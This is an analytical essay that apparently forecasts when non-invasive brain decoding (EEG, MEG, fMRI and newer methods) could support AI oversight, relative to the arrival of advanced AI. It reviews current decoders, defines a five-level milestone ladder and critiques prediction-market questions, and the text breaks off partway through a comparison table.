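# Forecasting when non-invasive brain reading will arrive relative to advanced AI

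## The two technologies and why their order matters

Non-invasive brain scanning measures brain activity from outside the head. Neurologists use it to examine patients with epilepsy or stroke, and psychologists use it to study perception, language and movement. Since the 2000s, researchers have also tried to use it to infer mental content, meaning what a person is perceiving, thinking, intending or believing, as opposed to general states such as drowsiness.

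Some people who work on AI safety want to use brain recordings, which could give an AI system a fuller account of what people want than their words do, or help check whether the people who build and govern such systems are honest. Neither use will help if good enough scanners reach laboratories and governments only after the decisive years of AI development.

### What the scanners measure

Active neurons generate small electrical currents, and the blood vessels around them widen to deliver more oxygen. Each non-invasive method detects one of these two effects. The currents appear immediately but are hard to locate from outside the skull, while the change in blood flow is easier to locate but lags the neurons' activity by seconds.

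Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to recover language from the brain, lists a representative set-up with 128 electrodes, each taking about a thousand readings a second. The equipment is cheap and portable, but the signal weakens and spreads as it passes through bone and skin. *Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, puts the spatial resolution of EEG at a few centimetres. Eye movements and head motion also contaminate the recording.

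Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of the same currents and is as fast as EEG. Bone and skin hardly distort magnetic fields, so MEG locates activity more precisely than EEG does. Its precision is between millimetres and centimetres, according to *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026). The fields are tiny, and measuring them takes an elaborate and expensive installation. With both methods, many different arrangements of current inside the head would produce the same readings outside it (an inverse problem), so any map of the sources depends partly on assumptions.

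Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has different magnetic properties with and without oxygen, so the scanner can detect the change in blood oxygen when a brain region becomes active. It produces an image of the whole brain divided into small cubes called voxels. In a 2023 listening experiment by Tang and colleagues, tabulated by Yang and colleagues, the voxels were 2.6 millimetres wide and the scanner took one image every two seconds. A voxel of cortex that size contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. Someone speaking at an ordinary pace says about five words between images, and the blood response peaks three to six seconds after the neurons fire, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap.

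Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures the same change in the blood with light. A headset shines near-infrared light through the scalp, and detectors catch what scatters back. Oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood absorb the wavelengths differently. The equipment is portable and fairly cheap, but *Active Rehabilitation Technologies for Post-Stroke Patients* puts the light's depth limit at about 1.5 centimetres, so it reaches only the outer layers of the brain. The same review gives the instrument a temporal resolution of 0.1 seconds, though the change in the blood still takes seconds.

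Functional ultrasound sends thousands of pulses a second into the brain and tracks changes in blood volume from the echoes. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, gives a spatial resolution of about 0.1 millimetres and an effective temporal resolution of one to two seconds, both better than fMRI's. But the skull blocks about 90% of the signal. Surgeons have used the method during open-brain operations, researchers through artificial windows in patients with skull defects, and clinicians through the soft spot in newborns' skulls. It is not yet a working non-invasive method for healthy adults, as Edelman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had also concluded in *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*.

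A newer technique may get round that barrier. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic imaging of human brain function through intact adult skulls*, shone light into the head and recorded the ultrasound that haemoglobin gives off when it absorbs light. With 3,072 sensors they took 20 three-dimensional pictures a second, and the active regions corresponded to those in high-field fMRI. So far they have located responses to simple tasks, which is a long way from reading mental content, and the signal still lags neural activity because it depends on changes in the blood.

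Most of the figures in the table below follow Zhang's comparison.

| Method | What it picks up | Spatial resolution | Temporal resolution | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | 10 mm or worse | 1 ms | Blurring by the skull |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | About 5 mm | 1 ms | Size and cost |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen | 1–3 mm | 3 s or more | Slow signal, immobile scanner |
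| fNIRS | Blood oxygen near the surface | Roughly centimetres | Seconds | Shallow reach |
| Functional ultrasound | Blood volume | 0.1 mm | 1–2 s | The adult skull |
| Electrodes in the cortex | Firing of neurons | A single neuron | Under 1 ms | Surgery, small area |

These numbers make the instruments look somewhat better than they are. Yang and colleagues point out that voxel size and the interval between readings describe how finely a device samples the brain, but the device may be unable to tell signals apart at that scale.

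Implants record from inside the skull. Surgeons can insert fine electrodes into the cortex, where they register single neurons, or lay a strip of larger ones on the brain's surface, where each picks up the combined activity of around 500,000 neurons. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio of such recordings at about 100 times that of scalp EEG. But implants require surgery, their signal tends to degrade over time, and they cover little of the brain. One speech implant in the survey by Yang and colleagues has 256 electrodes, all in one region of the cortex. Edelman and colleagues note that only patients in clinical trials receive these devices, which makes them a poor fit for any scheme that has to scan large numbers of healthy people or a reluctant official.

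### From recordings to content

A brain recording is a table of numbers, and turning it into words or pictures takes a decoder, a trained model that maps measured brain activity to text, images or labels. To build one, researchers scan a volunteer for hours while playing stories or showing photographs, and they log what the person heard or saw at each moment. A separate AI model converts each stimulus into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar meanings or pictures. The decoder is then trained to predict, from brain activity, the embedding of what the person was perceiving at the time. Researchers test it on recordings they kept out of training. Some systems turn the predicted embedding into an output by retrieval, in which the decoder ranks a bank of candidate images and picks the best match, as in *CORTIVA* (2026), which works with EEG and MEG. Others feed the embedding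 to a generative model, which produces a new picture or sentence. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) describes several fMRI systems of this kind.

Retrieval can succeed only if the right answer is in the bank. The problem with generation is subtler. The model produces fluent sentences and plausible pictures however poor the brain signal is, so a convincing output may come more from the model than from the brain. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) gives this as one reason why claims to turn EEG into unrestricted text remain in dispute.

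Researchers train decoders mostly on perception because, as Yang and colleagues explain, presented language has known content and timing. Nobody can log which private thought a volunteer had at which second. Tang and colleagues therefore took a decoder they had trained on listening, ran it while volunteers silently imagined telling a story, and compared the output with accounts the volunteers recorded separately. The gap between perception and thought matters for oversight because overseers usually want to know what someone believes or intends, and rarely what they are hearing.

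### Advanced AI and its oversight

Advanced AI usually means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they differ on how capable a system must be to qualify, which changes when they expect it to arrive. Overseeing such a system means finding out what it is doing, correcting it when it goes wrong, and holding the people who control it accountable. Much of this now depends on human judgement. People rate or compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. However, raters get tired and sometimes approve work that only looks right. Oversight is part of what researchers call the alignment problem, the wider task of making an AI system's behaviour fit human values and intentions.

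Brain-based oversight is any use of brain measurements to guide AI systems or to check the people responsible for them. The two kinds differ in whose brain is scanned and why.

Brain feedback uses human brain signals to train or supervise an AI system. For example, a rater might wear an EEG cap while judging a model's answers, so that training could use the brain's reaction as well as the rating. One known candidate signal is the error-related potential, a voltage the brain produces within half a second of an incorrect action. Jain and colleagues report that it is large enough to detect from a single occurrence.

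Neural lie detection means inferring from brain measurements whether a person is deceiving or hiding knowledge. Several companies have taken a commercial interest in it, according to Geneva Academy's *In Brief Neurotechnologies Impacts on Civil Criminal Justice Systems* (2026). A short forum post, *Reduce AGI risks using modern lie detection technology*, proposes asking AGI researchers whether they are spies while scanning their brains, though the 99% accuracy figure it cites is a company's own claim. The essay *Don't build mindreading* argues against such tools because dictators would gain most from them. One commenter replied that they could also be used to screen candidates for positions of power.

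### The timing problem

In January 2023 sixteen technical researchers and specialists met for two hours to ask whether neurotechnology, the tools for measuring or altering the brain, could help with the alignment problem. Lisa Thiergart published the organisers' account, *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, on the forum LessWrong that May. After a keynote by David Dalrymple, the participants brainstormed and sorted their ideas into six clusters:

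- **Extracting human knowledge:** recording brains to capture the values and reasoning that text and images leave out.
- **Enhancing humans:** improving people's abilities, for example so that safety researchers can work faster or cooperate better.
- **Understanding how people form values:** studying the process in order to train AI systems in a similar way.
- **Cyborgism:** interleaving human and AI thinking.
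- **Whole brain emulation:** running a working copy of a human brain on a computer.
- **Creating a reward signal:** using people's brain responses, or their measured well-being, as the score that an AI system's training tries to raise.

The reward-signal cluster is the same idea as brain feedback, and extracting human knowledge overlaps with it. Neural lie detection is not one of the six.

Participants then ranked the clusters on four variables: timeline (how long the interfaces would take to develop if neuroscience progressed very well), feasibility (how likely the approach was to work, given good enough neurotechnology and AI), impact (how much it would benefit alignment if it were certain to succeed), and cost. They ranked the clusters with the highest expected impact as the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, because participants thought it might be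 slow and difficult without having a similarly high impact.

This raises the worry that the most valuable neurotechnologies may not be ready when AGI arrives. Participants agreed that the longer a technology takes relative to AI, the less it is likely to contribute, and they discussed responses ranging from better estimates of AGI's arrival to slowing AI down. The organisers also gave reasons to expect delay: brain data depend on recording equipment, hardware has historically improved more slowly than software, and brain devices face ethical and regulatory reviews that other alignment research mostly avoids. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Neuroscience* (2026), which has no stake in the alignment debate, likewise describes discovery in the field as slow and its yearly advances as mostly incremental. Meanwhile, at a workshop on whole brain emulation later in 2023, Thiergart (2023),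 in *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023*, cut her estimate of the time left before dangerous AI from ten years to five.

The rankings are weak evidence. They give only an order, so the slowest cluster might need two years more than the next slowest, or thirty. Participants chose their own breakout rooms and each room ranked a single variable, so the link between impact and delay compares the opinions of different small groups (about five people each, if they split evenly). Nobody chose the cost room, so the organisers quickly filled in that ranking themselves and advised readers to treat it with caution. The instructions for ranking feasibility and impact used a scale of 1 to 5, although there were six clusters. With only six clusters, two rankings must agree almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

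A bigger limitation is that the exercise never compared the two timelines. Its instructions set AI timelines aside as "a controversial, but separable, topic". The clusters also lump together projects as different as a wearable headset and a complete emulated brain, and the slowness of the second is little evidence about the first. The organisers drew a similar distinction when they wrote that mapping the brain synapse by synapse might not scale to a whole human brain before AGI, whereas coarse whole-brain methods such as fMRI produce useful results throughout their development. Brain reading from outside the head belongs with the coarse methods, so it may be less exposed to the timing problem than the overall ranking suggests, but the workshop produced no dates from which to estimate how much less.

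### The steps of a forecast

To supply those dates, forecasters first have to define the brain-reading milestone, the level of non-invasive decoding whose arrival is in question. The definition needs to be precise because "mind reading" could cover anything from telling which of two pictures someone is looking at to transcribing an unspoken plan. Comparing present decoders with the definition shows how much progress is still needed. Forecasters can estimate how long that will take from trends in data and sensors, the histories of earlier technologies, and the forecasts of crowds, experts and companies.

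The AI milestone, the level of AI capability against which brain reading is timed, needs its own definition and range of dates. A forecast should then compare the full ranges for both technologies, because the one with the later median date can still arrive first. It should also allow for deployment lag, the time between a first demonstration and use that is reliable and widespread enough to matter, because a striking laboratory result the year before AGI would probably change very little. The resulting odds have different implications for brain feedback and neural lie detection, and they help determine which parts of each are worth developing now.

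## Defining the brain-reading milestone

Researchers use the phrase "decoding imagined speech" for very different achievements. In *Neural Decoding as Cognitive Inference* (2026), six people imagined speaking while wearable-type MEG sensors recorded them, and the decoder only had to choose among three categories of meaning. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) used electrodes in the cortex of people with severe speech impairments to transcribe whole imagined sentences from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates of 26% to 54%. Two forecasters could give very different dates for "imagined speech" just because they have different achievements in mind.

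### What a definition has to settle

The kind of mental content matters most, whether it is something the person perceives, tries to say, imagines on instruction, or thinks without prompting. Decoding generally gets harder as the content becomes more private. For one of Kunz and colleagues' volunteers, a classifier told seven words apart with 98% accuracy when he or she tried to say them aloud and 73% when he or she imagined saying them (guessing would give 14%). The team also asked people to think about things like a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when people tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The electrodes were under the skull, so a clear signal was evidently not enough to decode these thoughts reliably, although the electrodes covered only a small patch of cortex.

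It is also hard to check whether a decoder has read private content correctly. An imagined picture leaves no outside record, so a person has no way to contest the decoder's output (*Seeing Without Seeing*, 2026). Experimenters also cannot check that volunteers had the thoughts they report (*Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, 2026). Cueing each thought fixes its timing, but the recording then includes the brain's response to the cue. In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) generated text descriptions of videos that people recalled, so the descriptions could at least be compared with the videos. Testing a decoder on freely chosen thoughts requires a record that the person makes without seeing the decoder's output.

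Decoders also differ in the range of answers they can give. A closed-set decoder picks from a list, while an open-vocabulary one can produce any sentence. Closed-set scores are easy to misread because the score expected from random guessing depends on how many guesses count. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) ranks entries by how often the word a person heard is among the decoder's ten best guesses from a list of 50, so random guessing scores 20%. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* also gives a score of 20% on 50 words, but it counts only the single best guess, so that score is ten times the 2% expected from random guessing.

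Word overlap with the correct sentence can be a misleading measure of how well a system decodes open-ended text. Yang and colleagues compare three systems that generate text from the EEG of people reading. EEG-to-Text had the most word overlap, but when its output had to be matched to the right sentence among 24, accuracy was exactly at chance. SemKey had less overlap, but its output was matched to the right sentence 16% of the time, about four times chance.

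Whether a method needs the person's cooperation is a separate question from how accurate it is. Mecacci and Haselager (2017), in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading*, distinguish enforceability (whether a method works against someone's will) from concealability (whether it works without their knowledge). People can ruin a scan by moving, which is easy to spot, or by thinking about something else, which is harder. According to *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025), what people imagine or recall can be decoded above chance only when they actively engage in a controlled task, and even then poorly.

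The hours of training data a decoder needs from each person affect both cost and consent. The fMRI language decoder that Tang and colleagues built failed when they trained it on other people's brain data, so nobody could use it on a person who had not first spent hours in the scanner. *Seeing Without Seeing* warns that newer methods are weakening this protection by needing less data from each person. Mantegna and colleagues are testing how little data per person is enough, through a competition that supplies 80 hours of recordings from one volunteer, 40, 20 or 10 minutes from others, and none from a final eight.

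A definition should also cover the equipment, the delay before an answer, and any help the decoder gets. *Towards decoding individual words* relied on knowing when each word began, which nobody would know for a private thought. A decoder can even use timing instead of brain activity. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) describes a check that replaces the recordings with synthetic signals that keep only the timing structure. Brain2Qwerty, which uses MEG to work out what people are typing, passed because its accuracy fell from 35% of characters to 7%, near the chance level of 3%. The milestone should require a check of this kind.

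### A ladder of five levels

Yang and colleagues propose five levels for future brain interfaces: selecting commands, composing sentences, conveying a meaning before choosing the words, sharing an unfolding scene, and receiving ideas back through the brain. These levels are for people who want to communicate, and at every level the user can withhold or reject a message. That suits patients but doesn't cover people with something to hide. A scale for oversight has to start lower, with reading reactions people do not deliberately send, and end with reading people who resist.

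| Level | What the system recovers | Criterion | Oversight use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | Whether a cooperative person has noticed an error, or approves of what they see | Wearable device, 10 minutes of calibration, 80% correct on single events (chance 50%) | Basic brain feedback |
| 2. Perception | Which word a cooperative person is hearing or reading | 10 minutes of calibration, best guess from 50 words correct half the time (chance 2%) | Little by itself |
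| 3. Silent speech | Sentences a cooperative person composes and says silently | 2 hours of calibration, any vocabulary, at most 25% word errors | Recording reasoning that people can put into words |
| 4. Unworded thought | A cooperative person's decision or judgement before they phrase it | 90% correct between opposite choices on untrained topics (chance 50%) | Recording values and intuitions |
| 5. Hidden belief | Whether an unwilling person believes a given statement | No voluntary training data; catches 80% of deceivers and flags at most 1% of honest people | Neural lie detection |

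Every level requires sensors outside the head, test answers that the developers have not seen, and a control showing that the score depends on brain activity. The exact cut-offs are judgement calls. The 25% cut-off at level 3 is slightly better than the best large-vocabulary result that Kunz and colleagues got from implants, and would leave most sentences understandable.

The level 4 criterion adapts a test by Yang and colleagues. A person watches a wordless scene of a river and privately decides whether a boat should pass or be stopped. The scene disappears and the decoder reports the decision. The person then confirms their decision by choosing a picture. They learn which response goes with which picture only at that point, so the decoder cannot succeed by detecting a planned movement. In some trials, a second task interferes with silent speech. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even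 success in these trials would not prove that the person used no words.

Level 4 matters because people may never put much of their thinking into words. According to an article in The Conversation, even a perfect decoder of continuous narratives would miss most of mental life, which is a fast mixture of perceptions, memories and expectations. This is a good objection to calling level 3 "mind reading", but a weaker one to using it, since an overseer usually wants the answer to a particular question and can ask the person to think about it in words.

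At level 5 the false-alarm rate has to be very low because few people are likely to be hiding anything serious. If 10 out of 1,000 officials are, a system that meets the criterion would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 10 honest people, so slightly under half of its flags would be correct. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag about 50 honest people, and only about one flag in seven would be correct.

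The levels will not necessarily arrive in this order. A lie detector only has to output yes or no, which is no more information than level 1 provides. Mecacci and Haselager describe an fMRI experiment by Ponseti and colleagues that identified people with paedophilia by measuring general sexual arousal in response to pictures. It classified 95% of participants correctly, with no false positives. So a coarse reaction to carefully chosen pictures can reveal something very private. But the participants with paedophilia had already admitted it and were cooperating fully, and Mecacci and Haselager expect the method to do much worse on people who conceal it.

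Progress on the first four levels is therefore weak evidence about level 5. One commenter on *Don't build mindreading* similarly questioned why technology built for willing communication should also detect deception. Conversely, a narrow lie detector could arrive before anyone can transcribe silent speech.

### Which level each use needs

The simplest brain feedback needs only level 1. The rater wants the system to work, the experimenter knows which answer is on the screen, and training can average over thousands of judgements, so a signal that is wrong one time in five may still be useful. Level 2 adds little because the overseer already knows what the rater is looking at. More ambitious feedback, in which an AI system learns how experts reason, would need level 3 for the steps experts can put into words and level 4 for the steps they can't.

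Neural lie detection needs level 5 even if everyone scanned is a volunteer. An official with a secret could agree to the scan, keep still and silently count backwards to disrupt it. The test has to work on that official, and results from sincere volunteers do not show that it would. The same applies to the narrower task of testing whether someone recognises a document they deny having seen.

### What went wrong with existing questions

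Manifold, a prediction market where people bet play money, has a heavily traded question called *Will there be a very reliable way of reading human thoughts*, with versions for the end of 2024, 2025 and 2030. Any method can count, but the system should be able to predict a person's internal monologue, or their answers to questions, "with only minor errors". Consistently guessing a number between 1 and 100 that someone has thought of would be "strong evidence for YES".

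Traders soon raised cases that the definition didn't settle. On the 2024 version, they asked whether a very invasive method would count, and whether an answer could take weeks of work by several people. One bought YES shares after Meta announced an MEG system that reconstructs the pictures people are looking at. Traders also argued at length about researchers who had reconstructed a Pink Floyd song using electrodes in patients' brains. One called this decoding thoughts, and others replied that the patients were listening to the song, not thinking it. On the 2030 version, someone asked whether a person could first calibrate the device by counting to 100 aloud, and the page shows no answer.

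The creator clarified in a comment that the method should match the "mind reading" of fiction by decoding most verbal thoughts, making out clear mental images, and recovering a choice from a set. This changed the question, because the description joined its criteria with "or" while the comment joined a longer list with "and". A trader on the 2025 version proposed counting any laboratory method that recovered inner monologue, mental imagery or a hidden guess with 98% accuracy. This sets an accuracy threshold, but a method could still qualify by doing only the easiest of three very different tasks.

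Identifying a number someone has in mind may be very easy. One trader asked about the P300, a voltage that rises roughly 300 milliseconds after someone sees an item they were waiting for. EEG spellers, which flash letters on a screen, have long used this signal, and Yang and colleagues cite people with the paralysing disease ALS who used an EEG speller at home for up to 18 months. If the screen showed 100 numbers instead of letters, similar equipment could probably find the one the person was thinking of. This would fit the example in the description, though few traders would call it mind reading.

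The market price on this question therefore reflects both traders' beliefs about the technology and their guesses about what the creator will accept. One trader put the chance of a misleading resolution at perhaps 20%.

Manifold's *Will major tech company announce functional brain-computer interface* has a different weakness. It resolves on a company's announcement of a device that reads "complex human thoughts" with "a high degree of accuracy". The criteria set no accuracy threshold, allow implants, and include emotions among their examples of complex thoughts. Experts must verify the announcement, but the criteria don't describe a test, so a level 1 device might qualify if the company marketed it confidently enough.

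Other forecasting questions precisely define different milestones. Manifold's *Will cheap, portable, general purpose non-invasive brain-computer interfaces be commercially available* requires a device that costs about as much as a smartphone and is on sale in large shops, but a headset that detects a few commands could meet every condition. Manifold's *By what year will non-invasive brain-computer interfaces for general consumers be used* also counts devices that only stimulate the brain. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA grant market approval for a brain-computer interface* (2025) has the most precise wording of the group and resolves from the US medical regulator's own records, but it covers only implants.

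Some published forecasts have no resolvable outcome. The essay *Cause Area* suggests that a concerted effort could advance neurotechnologies within 10 to 20 years to the point where they might "meaningfully benefit AI safety". Its readers could disagree in 2042 about whether that had happened.

### A version that could be resolved

The "very reliable" question comes closest to level 3, and a version of it at that level could read as follows.

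> By 31 December 2030, will anyone publish a test in which a non-invasive system transcribes sentences that people compose and say silently, and which meets all of these conditions?
>
> 1. All sensors are outside the head. A scanner of any size or price qualifies.
> 2. At least 20 adults take part, with at most two hours of calibration each. The results include everyone who starts.
> 3. On a signal, each person composes a new sentence of at least eight words, on any subject, and says it silently. Each person does this at least 30 times.
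> 4. Within an hour, and without human editing, the system sends its transcript to an independent referee. The person types the sentence without seeing the transcript.
> 5. Across all participants, wrong, missing and added words total at most 25% of the words typed.
> 6. The error rate is at least 75% when the referee swaps in recordings from other trials, and also when the decoder receives only muscle and eye signals.
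> 7. The results appear in a peer-reviewed journal or come from a public competition with hidden answers. Any condition that the publication does not report counts as failed.

Demonstrations that involve implants, songs, viewed pictures, number games or weeks of analysis clearly do not meet the milestone. The control for muscle activity addresses another trader's question about reading the small tongue movements that can accompany silent speech. The definition allows calibration up to a stated limit.

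One remaining problem is that people may misremember their exact wording, which would raise the error rate and make a wrong NO more likely than a wrong YES. The test would also be expensive, and a capable system could exist for years before anyone ran it. A competition like the one Mantegna and colleagues organise would shorten that wait.

Level 3 is the most useful single brain-reading milestone because it is the lowest level at which the content comes from the person and has not already appeared on the experimenter's screen. It should not stand in for the other levels, because the simplest brain feedback could be ready well before Level 3, and reaching Level 3 would not show that lie detection works.

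## Measuring what non-invasive decoders can do now

The most accurate non-invasive transcripts of new sentences come from people who are typing them. Typing is easier to decode because each letter goes with a particular finger movement, which produces a strong signal, and because the keyboard records which key was pressed. Decoders recover much less when people only listen to speech. Imagined speech matters more for oversight, but it has the least evidence.

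### Typed sentences

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Brain2Qwerty, a decoder developed at Meta. The researchers recorded 35 skilled typists in Spain, 20 with EEG and 20 with MEG (five people did both), for just under an hour each. A screen showed a short Spanish sentence one word at a time. The volunteer waited a second and a half, then typed the sentence from memory without seeing the typed letters. The decoder predicted each key from half a second of brain data, then revised its predictions using the rest of the sentence and the statistics of Spanish spelling.

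With MEG, the decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average, ranging from 19% for the best volunteer to 45% for the worst. With EEG, it got 67% wrong. The later journal version gives 29% for MEG and 65% for EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. Always guessing the most common character would be wrong about 86% of the time, so the decoder did better than chance with EEG, but it rarely produced readable text.

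*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) describes a second version, Brain2Qwerty v2. Nine volunteers each spent ten hours in an MEG scanner, listening to sentences and then typing them, for a total of 22,000 sentences. The original decoder needed the exact time of every keystroke, but v2 finds the letters in a continuous recording. It got 39% of words wrong on average and 22% wrong for the best volunteer. The news site The Decoder reports that 28% of that volunteer's sentences were decoded without errors.

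The two versions' scores don't show how much the method improved. Version 2 got 31% of characters wrong, about the same as version 1. It had ten times as much data per person, but its task was harder because it had to work without keystroke times and decode far more varied sentences.

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) compares the new system's 61% word accuracy with 8% for "other non-invasive methods". The 8% probably refers to an fMRI decoder from 2023 that was built to paraphrase stories people were hearing. That is a different task, and counting exact words is a poor way to score a paraphrase. Meta also describes the system as capable of real-time decoding, but *The Decoder* reports that the system still can't be used in real time.

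Brain2Qwerty mainly detects the brain signals that control finger movements. The first version's wrong letters tended to be close to the right key on the keyboard, and Lévy and colleagues concluded that it relied primarily on motor signals. An ordinary keyboard would capture the same sentences with almost no errors. More importantly for an overseer, the system would probably reveal very little about a sentence someone thought of and chose not to type.

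Mantegna and colleagues see no clear path from this work to patients who can't move their fingers, but results from implants give some reason for optimism. Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) decoded typing from two people with paralysis who only attempted the finger movements, as reported in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*. So electrodes in the cortex can detect the signal even when the fingers don't move, but MEG would have to detect it from outside the head.

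### Heard words

In much of the work on speech, volunteers listen to audiobooks in an MEG scanner. The usual test is to identify which of 50 common words a person heard at a given moment. *Towards decoding individual words*, the source of the 20% score in the previous section, introduced an influential method for this task and tested it on data from 723 people. Later work showed that most of the method's advantage could come from something other than brain activity.

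The method takes a three-second clip of the recording from the start of each word and processes all the clips from a sentence together. People say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring clips overlap. The network can line up the shared part to estimate the time between the starts of two words, and so roughly how long the first one lasted. A short gap makes "a" more likely than "because", regardless of what the brain was doing.

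*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* measured the effect using about 80 hours of recordings from one volunteer. Guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| What the network received | Correct word out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Real recordings, whole sentence together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal with the same overlaps | 22.0% |
| Only the time between words | 22.9% |
| Artificial signal with no overlaps | 5.8% |
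| Real recordings, one word at a time | 9.5% |

The 9.5% is the best estimate here of what the brain data contributed, and it is well above chance. Oddly, an artificial signal with no overlaps still scored 5.8%, perhaps because the network could still use each word's position in the sentence. The same problem appeared in data from another 32 volunteers. In two older reading datasets, where every word stayed on screen for the same length of time, the original method had never outperformed decoding the words separately.

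A decoder can also pick up information that its low accuracy score doesn't reflect. *Technical Report MEG2text* (2026) describes a decoder that scored certain words higher when the person heard them, but never high enough to rank them among its ten best guesses.

Sentence decoding improved once the timing problem was fixed. *Removing Timing Shortcuts* built 100 short patient requests, such as asking for water, from a vocabulary of 92 words. The decoder scored each word separately, and a language model then helped choose a plausible sentence. Together they got 65.6% of words wrong with one recording per word and 36.6% with five. The language model alone, given only the number of words, got 73.8% wrong, so the brain data helped.

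However, the volunteer never heard these sentences. The researchers assembled them from recordings of the individual words in other contexts. They also told the decoder when each word began and gave the language model a prompt describing the patient setting. With a generic prompt, the error rate rose to 55.2%.

Results on ordinary sentences are much worse. The first result significantly better than chance came only in 2025, in *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* by Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026) puts the best reported word error rate for this kind of decoding at 88%. Yang and colleagues describe another attempt, with ten hours of MEG per participant, that got 65.8% of characters wrong, about the same error rate as Brain2Qwerty with EEG. Mantegna and colleagues consider open-vocabulary decoding of speech out of reach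 for current non-invasive systems, so their competition uses single words.

### Stories, videos and pictures from fMRI

According to Physics World, non-invasive systems typically decoded only single words or short phrases before 2023, when *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* introduced the first fMRI decoder to produce continuous text. Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023) trained the decoder separately for three people. Each listened to about 16 hours of stories, according to Matuschak's reading notes. A language model proposed continuations of the text, a second model predicted the brain response to each, and the decoder kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

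The output is a loose paraphrase. In one story the narrator says "i don't have my driver's license yet", and one volunteer's decoded text reads "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". But when the narrator lights a cigarette with her last match, the same volunteer's text is about a needle filled with blood. When scored word by word, 92% to 94% of the output was wrong. Matuschak calls this measure misleading because the decoder aims for the gist. But readers can easily find resemblances between two stories about everyday life once they know which ones to compare. A fairer test is whether the output can be matched to the right passage among many.

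The decoder also recovered some of the gist of silent films and of stories that volunteers imagined telling. Its main limit is that it needs hours of data from each person. Brain2Qwerty v2 suggests that this requirement may be easing. *Text Without Typing* reports that adding the other volunteers' recordings cut the typical person's word errors by more than a quarter, although everyone still supplied hours of their own data.

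Volunteers could defeat the fMRI decoder even after helping to train it. When they silently named animals or told themselves a different story while one was playing, its performance dropped.

Horikawa's study provides the strongest evidence so far about decoding content that people have not put into words. Six volunteers each spent about 17 hours in the experiments, most of it watching more than 2,000 short silent videos. Online workers wrote 20 captions for each video, and a language model turned the captions into embeddings. A decoder then learned to predict these embeddings from brain activity. To produce a description, the software started with a blank and went through 100 rounds of trying different words and keeping the versions whose embeddings were closest to the prediction.

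For videos the decoder had not been trained on, its descriptions identified the right video out of 100 about half the time, compared with 1% by guessing. Volunteers then closed their eyes and recalled a video. For the best of them, the descriptions identified it nearly 40% of the time. Results barely changed when Horikawa left out data from the brain's language areas, so the decoder was probably not just picking up volunteers' silent verbal descriptions.

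The volunteers were recalling videos on cue, though, rather than thinking freely. They had practised linking each video to a written description, which they read just before recalling the video. Because the blood response is slow, some of the response to the text could have carried over into the recall period. But Horikawa found that accuracy was lower during the reading period, close to chance for most volunteers, so carry-over is unlikely to explain the whole result. The main scores also came from averaging five repetitions, but single attempts produced understandable descriptions too.

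Horikawa also notes that the videos showed mostly ordinary scenes, so the method may partly rely on what usually happens. It is unclear whether it could correctly describe an unusual scene such as "a man bites a dog". An overseer looking for unusual plans would need a method that could do this.

Decoders are most accurate on photographs. The decoder in *Reconstructing the Mind's Eye* (2023) identified which of 982 photographs one volunteer had seen with 93.2% accuracy, compared with 0.1% by guessing. Many of the photographs were similar, including more than a dozen of zebras, so the result shows that fMRI captures a lot of visual detail. The decoder used brain responses averaged over three viewings of each photograph, and the data set took 30 to 40 hours of scanning per person. *Neurons++* (2026) still uses the same data set.

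### The gap to implants

The best benchmark for decoding private speech is the implant experiment by Kunz and colleagues, in which the decoder got 26% to 54% of the words in imagined sentences wrong. No non-invasive result comes close on a comparable task. The MEG decoder for imagined speech only chose among three categories.

The gap between implants and non-invasive decoders is easier to measure when people move or try to move. Implants decode attempted speech with a word error rate as low as 2.5%, according to Mantegna and colleagues, and typing with an error rate under 2%, according to The Decoder. Brain2Qwerty v2's error rate is about 20 times as high, and its volunteers physically typed. It also needs far more data. Jude and colleagues calibrated their implant with as few as 30 sentences, whereas each Brain2Qwerty v2 volunteer typed about 2,400.

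| Experiment | Task | People and time each | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lévy and colleagues | Typing, MEG | 20 people, 0.9 hours | 32% of characters wrong | About 86% by guessing |
| Lévy and colleagues | Typing, EEG | 20 people, 0.9 hours | 67% of characters wrong | About 86% by guessing |
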